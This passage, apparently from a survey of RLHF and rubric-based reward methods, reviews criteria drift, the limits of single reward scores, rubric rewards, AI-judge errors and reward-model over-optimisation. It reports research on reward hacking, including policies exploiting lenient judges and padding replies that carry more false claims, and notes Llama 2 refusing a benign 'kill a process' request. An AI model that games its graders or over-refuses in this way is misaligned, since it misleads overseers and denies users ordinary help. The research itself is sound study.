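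### Standards that form during grading

Shankar and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" for the way people revise their standards as they grade. They recruited nine practitioners through Twitter who had built products on language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's task was to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. Participants spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and searches for automatic checks that agree with those marks.

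Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, and marked an output bad if a single item wasn't. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink the rule on hashtags after noticing that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others just "Nike".

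One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output that didn't seem bad, to be consistent with earlier marks. Those two marks reflected a standard the participant no longer held, although consistency is normally good in labelling. A reward model using marks like these would be trained as if the first ten and the last ten reflected the same standard.

The study was small, but Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in *Who's Keeping Score?*, when they watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for résumés, essays, products and simulated patients. The practitioners discovered their criteria gradually while looking at the model's work, and one wondered whether their list would ever be complete.

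A direct way to test for criteria drift is to ask people for their criteria before and after they see any outputs. Szymanski and colleagues did this with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. For each of three scenarios, participants wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then read three outputs and revised or added to their list. They kept finding new criteria to add. For example, after a model recommended the paleo diet, one dietitian wrote that the advice should not include it.

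Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is a real change in people's standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. After seeing the outputs, experts and lay users had more similar criteria, which often concerned features the outputs happened to have, such as bullet points or an encouraging tone. The same happened with language models that went through the same two stages. Since everyone working on a scenario read the same three outputs, the study can't show whether different outputs would have led to different criteria. Giving two groups different outputs, then having both judge the same new ones, would help answer that.

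The examples suggest that people revise their stated criteria for more than one reason. The dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet also ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so she probably objected to paleo all along and only thought to mention it after seeing the output. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule seem to have adjusted their standard to what the model could do. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether such changes last, but *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a study in which people re-rated the same ideas later, to separate changes in their standards from changes in the outputs.

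Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because people adapted them to the outputs they saw. If so, reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it keeps producing new kinds of output, and even a carefully written rubric would need revising as the model changes.

### Can one score stand for what people want?

RLHF reduces all of this to one number for each output. The justification comes largely from economics:

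1. People's preferences are complete, transitive and stable. Complete means that, for any two outputs, a person either prefers one or values them equally. Transitive means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
2. A utility function, which assigns a number to every output, can represent such preferences.
3. People's choices follow this function apart from random errors, so a reward model fitted to enough choices will recover it.

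If all three premises hold, a policy that earns more reward gives people more of what they want. Critics have challenged each of them.

Wang objects to completeness. Suppose a manager has no preference between a warm draft and a firm one. We can test whether the manager values them equally by adding something slightly useful to the warm draft, such as a tracking number. If the two drafts were exactly equal before, the manager should now prefer the warm one. If the manager still has no preference, the drafts were never equal, and the manager has no settled rate for trading warmth against firmness. A reward model cannot represent this because it must either score one draft higher or give both the same score, and equal scores would mean that the manager should prefer the warm draft once it includes the tracking number.

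Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, question the other two properties. They suggest that measured preferences may stop being transitive as the setting becomes more complex, though they don't measure how often this happens. An employee might prefer a short draft to a medium one and the medium one to a long one, but then prefer the long one to the short one after noticing how much the short one leaves out. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. They also argue that preferences keep shifting, even while a person labels a long series of examples. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also objects that current methods treat preferences as static and the same for everyone.

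The second premise rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies only to preferences that meet certain conditions, including completeness and transitivity, and Lambert concludes in a lecture that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Under the theorem, strength of preference is determined by people's choices between gambles, but RLHF raters compare finished outputs. The difference between two outputs' scores therefore comes from how often people choose one output over the other, which is why the Pell Grant lost.

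Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On this view, a rater comparing two unfamiliar drafts may have no existing ranking for their choice to reveal. If so, we would expect raters' criteria to drift.

They also challenge the third premise, because human errors are often systematic. The way a question is framed, or a number that someone has just seen, can push most people in the same direction, and collecting more choices doesn't cancel that out. A developer could try to fit a model of people's biases along with their preferences, but the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues a goal imperfectly and a person who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards. The developer therefore has to bring in assumptions about human error from elsewhere.

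The usual reply is that the score can be useful without being right. Nearly everyone would reject an email that insults the supplier or omits the order number, however warm they think an email should be, and a crude score is enough to steer a model away from such drafts. A single number also makes optimisation manageable. Labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which supports this reply.

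This is a good reason to use reward models, but it supports a weaker claim than the original argument did. A rough score can separate bad drafts from decent ones and still be wrong about which decent draft is best. The harder a developer optimises, the more the result depends on how the score ranks the decent drafts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Checking an email for completeness is probably one such task, but they argue that being a good general assistant is not.

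### Objective mismatch

A reward model can also predict people's choices well and still be a poor training objective. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this problem "objective mismatch". Developers measure how accurately the reward model predicts choices, how much reward the policy earns, and how the finished model performs in evaluations. Progress on one of these doesn't guarantee progress on the others, though developers tend to assume it does.

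A more accurate reward model can produce a worse assistant. Lambert's lecture calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Suppose one reward model predicts 75% of employees' choices between drafts and another 70%. The first might be better at spotting typos but give too much credit to long apologies. Since the assistant rarely makes typos, training with that model would mostly teach it to apologise at length.

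Lambert and Calandra trace the mismatch to three habits. Developers take rising reward as a sign that the model is improving, rely on evaluations that cover only part of what users do, and assume that a reward model trained to predict people's choices will also work as a target for optimisation. In one symptom of the mismatch, Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a computer program. Reward models typically matched only 60% to 75% of the human choices held back for testing, and it was unclear how much of the remainder was due to model errors and how much to disagreement among people.

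Objective mismatch can occur even when the goal is clear. The term comes from research on robots and other systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions and use those predictions to plan. A predictor can be more accurate on average and still lead to worse plans if its errors occur in situations that matter to the plan. A robot's developer finds out about the mismatch when the task fails, but the final evaluation of the company's emails is another round of human judgement, which can share the reward model's faults.

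Lambert and Calandra give an argument and examples but don't measure the size of the mismatch experimentally. They suggest tracking evaluation results alongside reward throughout training to see where the two diverge. DPO removes one possible source of divergence, the gap between the reward model and the policy, but a policy trained with it can still get better at predicting people's choices without writing better emails.

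## Scoring open-ended work with rubrics and AI judges

A rubric states the scoring standard in words, whereas a reward model learns from people's choices, and nobody can look inside it to see why one email scored higher than another. A rubric is also easy to change. If the company wants emails under 80 words, it can add a line to the rubric, but a reward model would need new comparisons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI researchers adopted rubrics from education, first to test language models and later to train them.

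### From a vague goal to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the method. For each request:

1. A person or a language model writes a list of criteria that a good reply should meet, each with a yes-or-no answer.
2. The writer gives each criterion a weight.
3. The policy produces several replies.
4. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met in each reply.
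5. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the reply meets.

As a formula,

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where w₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and c₁ is 1 if reply y meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between requests with different numbers of criteria.

Suppose the assistant writes three drafts of the email about late parts, and the rubric has criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1.

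| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct order number | 3 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Asks the supplier to explain the delay | 2 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Names a person to contact | 1 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Most rubric training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each draft with the others for the same request. A draft's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training makes draft A more likely and draft C less likely.

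If the rubric has only one criterion, its weight cancels and the reward is 1 or 0. When a program can check that criterion, for example by comparing a number with the right answer, the method is the same as RLVR.

A rubric can also mix criteria that a program can check with criteria that need a judge, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the reply without seeing the right answer, and a program compares that value with the right answer. The researchers also changed how points add up, so that a reply that fails an essential criterion earns nothing. Under the plain formula, draft C earns half the reward even though the supplier can't tell which order it is about. Their method beat ordinary RLVR by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across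 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data.

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. A policy with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them against these criteria. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric method did up to 31% better than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

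Both figures are relative gains, and neither was achieved with the formula above. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the reply a single score from 1 to 10. The weighted share performed worse, and Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weights can be brittle.

Reference answers also account for much of the benefit. In a smaller test on HealthBench prompts, training on scores from a judge with neither a rubric nor a reference answer gave a result of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric that a model had written from the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%. A rubric that a model had written without the reference answer gave 32.0%, about the same as the reference answer alone.

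GPT-4o-mini graded both the training replies and the HealthBench replies, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also have done well on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key.

### When the judge is wrong

A rubric score can rise without the reply improving, either because the judge credits criteria that the reply doesn't meet or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these two causes.

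To measure judge error, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and keeping everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the replies against the same rubrics. On replies from the model before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

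Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for. They measured how much of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | New medical credit rejected | New science credit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

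A judge's error rate on a fixed set of replies is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about one medical criterion in ten. But training reinforces whatever the judge credits, so the policy kept producing replies that GPT-4o-mini overrated. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

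Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three types. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the reply had only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the exact one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Better judges therefore seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

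*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The reply only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon tested how often AI judges give credit for a criterion that a reply doesn't meet. They took 1,000 training replies that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, the judges gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. Removing the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit much less than it should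 have.

One such mistake can reverse a training update. Draft C is the only draft without an order number. If the judge wrongly credits it with one, its reward rises from 0.50 to 1.00 and the group's average rises to 0.83. Draft C's advantage then goes from −1.2 to +1.2, while draft A's falls to 0 and draft B's to −1.2, so training favours draft C.

A panel of frontier models could catch these errors, but running one throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled ten replies to each prompt, and measured how much less probable those replies became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being given it. The difference tracked the panel's scores closely in all four runs, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's, whereas GPT-4o-mini's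 scores rose almost to the end.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare the medical model before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel's models preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's reply on 78.4% when they were not.

The panel also rated the replies on 7-point scales without using the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The trained model had learned to write long replies that covered more of the listed points but contained more false claims.

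The researchers think the cause lies in what rubrics usually list. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a medical answer should contain, but an answer can mislead people in too many ways to list. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to 42.5%, while its score on the others fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the researchers didn't try training with more weight on errors.

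A better judge helped here too, roughly halving the loss of overall quality on medical prompts, but it cannot score a reply on a criterion that isn't in the rubric. The evidence that rubrics leave things out also depends on AI judges' opinions of overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel of AI judges with human experts on individual criteria, which doesn't show how well the panel judges a whole reply.

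### Rubrics that change during training

A developer could look at the policy's responses and add criteria that the rubric is missing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a method called OnlineRubrics. Suppose someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two replies mention this, but one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Both get full marks, but a model that sees them side by side can write a criterion that distinguishes them.

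At each training step, OnlineRubrics works as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight replies to a prompt, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model looks at the replies in pairs, one from each source, and writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover. It must base every new criterion on one of the two replies.
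3. The language model merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the policy's replies on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues compared this with training on fixed, human-written rubrics. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares replies to general requests, the win rate rose from 46.4% with fixed rubrics to 55.0% when the comparison model was the previous policy. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Writing criteria from pairs of replies also worked better than writing them from one reply at a time, which gave a win rate of 48.1% on AlpacaEval.

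Much of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from longer replies. OnlineRubrics raised the model's win rate by 25 points from the 30.0% it had before any rubric training. After a correction for length, the win rate rose only from 28.2% to 30.4%. Fixed rubrics produced no gain on the corrected measure.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used changing rubrics to train a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write long reports with citations. The project first appeared in November 2025. Its rubrics draw on search results as well as replies:

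1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model writes a set of permanent criteria from the results.
2. At each step, the policy researches the question several times and writes a report each time.
3. The language model reads all the reports, along with what the policy found in its searches, and writes new criteria. Some reward useful things that only certain reports contain. Others penalise tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.
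4. The judge scores every report on every criterion, and the policy learns from the scores.
5. The program deletes any new criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the rest by how widely their scores vary and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Deleting a criterion that every report meets removes no training signal at that step, because GRPO learns only from score differences within the group. The permanent criteria keep basic requirements in the rubric even when every report meets them.

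After imitation training, DR Tulu averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks for long reports. Reinforcement learning raised this to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. Training with only the permanent criteria came within about 2 points of the full method, so the changing criteria contributed little of this gain, though the gap widened as training went on. The method also worked without a stronger model. When the untrained version of the policy was used to write the criteria and judge the reports, 1,000 steps of training still added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

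### Repairs from 2026

If a policy finds a shortcut for meeting a criterion, a fixed rubric rewards that shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward less reliable by ignoring a new random selection of criteria at each step. It scores all the replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that the comparison within the group stays fair. On average, dropping criteria doesn't change the direction of the update, but it adds noise, especially for a reply that owes its advantage to one heavily weighted criterion.

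During training, GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked them every 20 steps. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. This is over-optimisation, which researchers had already measured for learned reward models. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score was 28.2% with the full rubric and 30.1% with dropout of half the criteria. On science questions, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none.

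Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. A developer who checked with the stronger judge and stopped training at the peak would have had a better model, one that scored 67.5% on science even without dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

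Dropout is less effective when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout and each is dropped independently half the time, both are absent only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole raises that share to 50%, and it improved results at every model size tested. Neither method adds criteria missing from the rubric.

RubricArmor looks for missing criteria before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether a reply names Paris as the capital of France, so a reply that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In each round, a language model tries to write a reply that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the flawed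 reply now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row bring no change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of replies where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better reply 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go. When the model described possible flaws without writing a flawed reply, its rubrics were right only 71.7% of the time. Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. The researchers didn't track reward hacking during training, so the evidence that RubricArmor prevents it is indirect.

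Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric aims to stop judges from giving credit for missing content. Its judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the reply meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used. MetaRubric also trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, such as a patient's age, each with a matching rubric. After each stage of training, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy keeps failing, and a language model may reword a criterion that proved unclear.

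Compared with GRPO and a fixed rubric, MetaRubric raised three models' accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 points. Its lead over the best of the other reinforcement learning algorithms was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once.

### Uncovering the goal or replacing it

When a rubric changes during training, the new criteria may express what people wanted all along, or they may amount to a different goal. Rezaei and colleagues support the first view with a proof. The proof assumes that a complete set of true criteria exists from the start and that the rubric contains only some of them. The error in each training update is then at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding true criteria lowers the limit on the error. But people who revise their standards while grading,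 a habit known as criteria drift, may not have started with a complete set.

Some evidence suggests that the new criteria served the original goal. Rezaei and colleagues also tested their models on fixed, human-written rubrics. Models trained with OnlineRubrics scored 63.2 on general requests, compared with 61.0 for models trained on fixed rubrics. On expert questions, the scores were 41.5 and 39.2. The criteria the language model added therefore didn't pull the policy away from the ones people had written, but these results can't show whether those people would have agreed with the additions.

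The added criteria also depend on what the policy writes. If every draft of an email is too long, comparing drafts won't produce a criterion about length. If one draft offers the supplier a choice of three delivery dates, the language model may treat this as an improvement and add a criterion that rewards it, although nobody at the company asked for such a choice.

MetaRubric guards against this by allowing changes to a criterion's wording but not to what it requires. A language model compares each revision with the original rubric, and the revision must also bring the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel. The ban on new requirements rules out some improvements. If managers decided halfway through training that emails should be under 80 words, MetaRubric's revision process could not add the rule. A person would have to change the original rubric.

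Even with this restriction, the final rubric did little for a new model trained on it from the start. Fan and Yoon found that this model scored 9.04 on hard HealthBench questions, barely above the untrained model's 8.83. MetaRubric had reached 13.02, and ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric had reached 10.56. Fan and Yoon suggest that the final rubric emphasises the errors a policy makes late in training, which may not help a model at the start. The rubric's weights, at least, partly reflect what the policy needed to learn at that stage, so a developer shouldn't read them as a record of what matters most.

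The most direct test is to ask the people who set the goal. The company could show its managers each new criterion, with a draft that meets it and one that doesn't, and ask whether they would have accepted the criterion at the start. They would probably accept a rule against blaming the supplier for the company's own mistake. They might see a rule about offering three delivery dates as a new idea, perhaps a good one, but by adopting it they would be choosing a new goal.

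### Where experts disagree

Automatic revision relies on a language model to decide which of two replies is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. They chose this task because automating such research would require models to evaluate ideas whose value is hard to verify. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs.

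Baig and colleagues estimated that, even after this filtering, an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to good research. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used very little text to reason and had no web search. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time. The experts might also agree less often on the pairs that the confidence filter removed, and a judge that scores open-ended work in training has to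 score pairs like those too.

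## When a model's outputs move beyond its reward model's training data

A reward model learns from outputs that the policy produced at one stage of training. As the policy changes, the reward model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar outputs, so its scores can become less accurate even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose the value of an email depends only on its length, and an email of L words is worth

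L/100 − (L/250)²

The first term is the benefit of extra information, and the second is the penalty for taking up the reader's time. Value peaks at 1.56, at about 312 words. The company doesn't know this formula. Its employees have compared only emails of 50 to 200 words, and its reward model can represent only a straight line. The line passes through the true values at 50 words (0.46) and 200 words (1.36), so it adds 0.006 points for every extra word.

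Between 50 and 200 words, the line is never off by more than 0.09 and ranks every pair of emails correctly, so a test on held-out comparisons in this range would show no errors. But at 600 words, the line gives 3.76, while the true value is 0.24, lower than that of a 50-word email. Training that lengthens the emails improves them up to 312 words and then makes them worse. Past 425 words, they are worse than 200-word emails, but the reward is still rising.

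### Over-optimisation

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Over-optimisation happens when training relies too heavily on a score that only approximates what people want, so the score can keep rising on new requests while the outputs get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models on those judgements. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's replies.

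They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score rose and then fell in both cases, following these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the improvement turns into a decline. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

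Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus a random error, both follow bell curves, and the error has a quarter of the variance of the true score. Picking high-scoring replies then partly means picking replies whose errors raised their scores, so the true score rises on average by only 80% as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think the true score fell mainly because the outputs left the range the reward model had learned from. They give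 answer length as an example, having seen policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

The experiment's main limitation is that it used a model, the gold model, in place of human judgement. It measured how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but couldn't test how well the gold model itself reflects what people want. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, always choosing the reply it scored higher, whereas people often disagree.

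Bai and colleagues had already seen something similar with human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one reward model while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Any developer can run this check, but it misses errors that the two reward models share. For example, two straight lines fitted to different halves of the company's short emails would both give a 600-word email a very high score.

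DPO can over-optimise too, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

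### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

How well the KL penalty prevents over-optimisation depends on its size, β. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's emails are normally distributed, with a mean of 125 words and a standard deviation of 40. The best policy weights each email by exp(r/β), where r is the email's reward, so a reward of 0.006 points per word raises the average length by 0.006 × 40²/β, or 9.6/β words.

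| Penalty β | Average length | KL divergence | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 125 words | 0 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 221 words | 2.9 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| 0.05 | 317 words | 11.5 | 2.06 | 1.54 |
| 0.02 | 605 words | 72 | 3.79 | 0.17 |

A penalty of 0.05 happens to stop the policy close to the ideal length, but someone at the company would have to read the emails to find this out, because the reward is even higher at a penalty of 0.02.

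In this example, the true value rises by d(0.34 − 0.051d), which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula. The reward rises by 0.34d, which is linear in the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues found roughly the same linear relationship early in their training runs. A real policy changes in many ways besides length, so the match in the true value shouldn't be given much weight.

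Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of different sizes and found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same for all of them, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty also measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is good. A small but well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour considerably. The best policy also depends exponentially on the reward, so if the reward model overrates a reply by half a point and β is 0.1, that policy produces the reply about 148 times as often as it should, relative to a correctly scored one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the usual measure of error suits reward models poorly because it averages over the reference model's outputs, while the optimised policy favours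 a different set.

The best size for the penalty depends partly on how much preference data the developer has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the largest achievable gain, which is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. If K is well below log M, the developer isn't making full use of the data. If it is well above, the policy moves further for no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 only doubles log M, so it justifies about twice the KL divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

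They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, but log M alone did almost as well and was slightly better in two of the ten tests. The results show steeply diminishing returns from more data but don't establish the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy, and the theory assumes that nobody chooses new comparisons in response to what the policy is doing.

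### Collecting fresh labels

When a reward model is extrapolating, the direct remedy is to ask people to judge the new outputs. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that collecting every label at the start led to strange play in Pong. In 2022, Bai and colleagues applied the remedy to a chatbot. Each week they had crowdworkers talk to their latest models, added the new comparisons to their data, and trained new reward models and policies. The early data contained few very good replies, so the reward models had little basis for telling good replies from excellent ones. The newer policies produced more very good replies. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, and a comparison that held the amount of data fixed supported this result.

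Suppose the company waits until the assistant is writing emails of 300 to 500 words and then collects new comparisons. The true values at 300 and 500 words are 1.56 and 1.00, so a line fitted only to these points slopes downwards, and training will shorten the emails. But that line gives a 50-word email a value of 2.26 instead of 0.46, so the assistant may end up writing emails that are far too short. Combining the old and new data doesn't solve this if the reward model is still a straight line. The best line through all four points slopes slightly upwards, so training would keep lengthening the emails. A reward model that could represent a curve would fit all four points exactly.

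Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of training in a small simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels. Each round went as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better reply in each pair.
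2. The researchers trained a new reward model, using the new comparisons alone, all the comparisons so far, or a sample of fixed size from every round.
3. They trained a policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps. It started from the base policy, the previous round's policy or a blend of earlier policies.

The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank over four rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences when each round restarted training from the base policy. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some over-optimisation.

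Using the comparisons from every round worked best, but by the fourth round this meant four times as many comparisons as in the first. Sampling from all the rounds without increasing the total worked just slightly better than using only the newest comparisons, so much of the benefit probably came from having more data. The old labels also stayed correct because the gold model's judgements never changed, which is not guaranteed with people.

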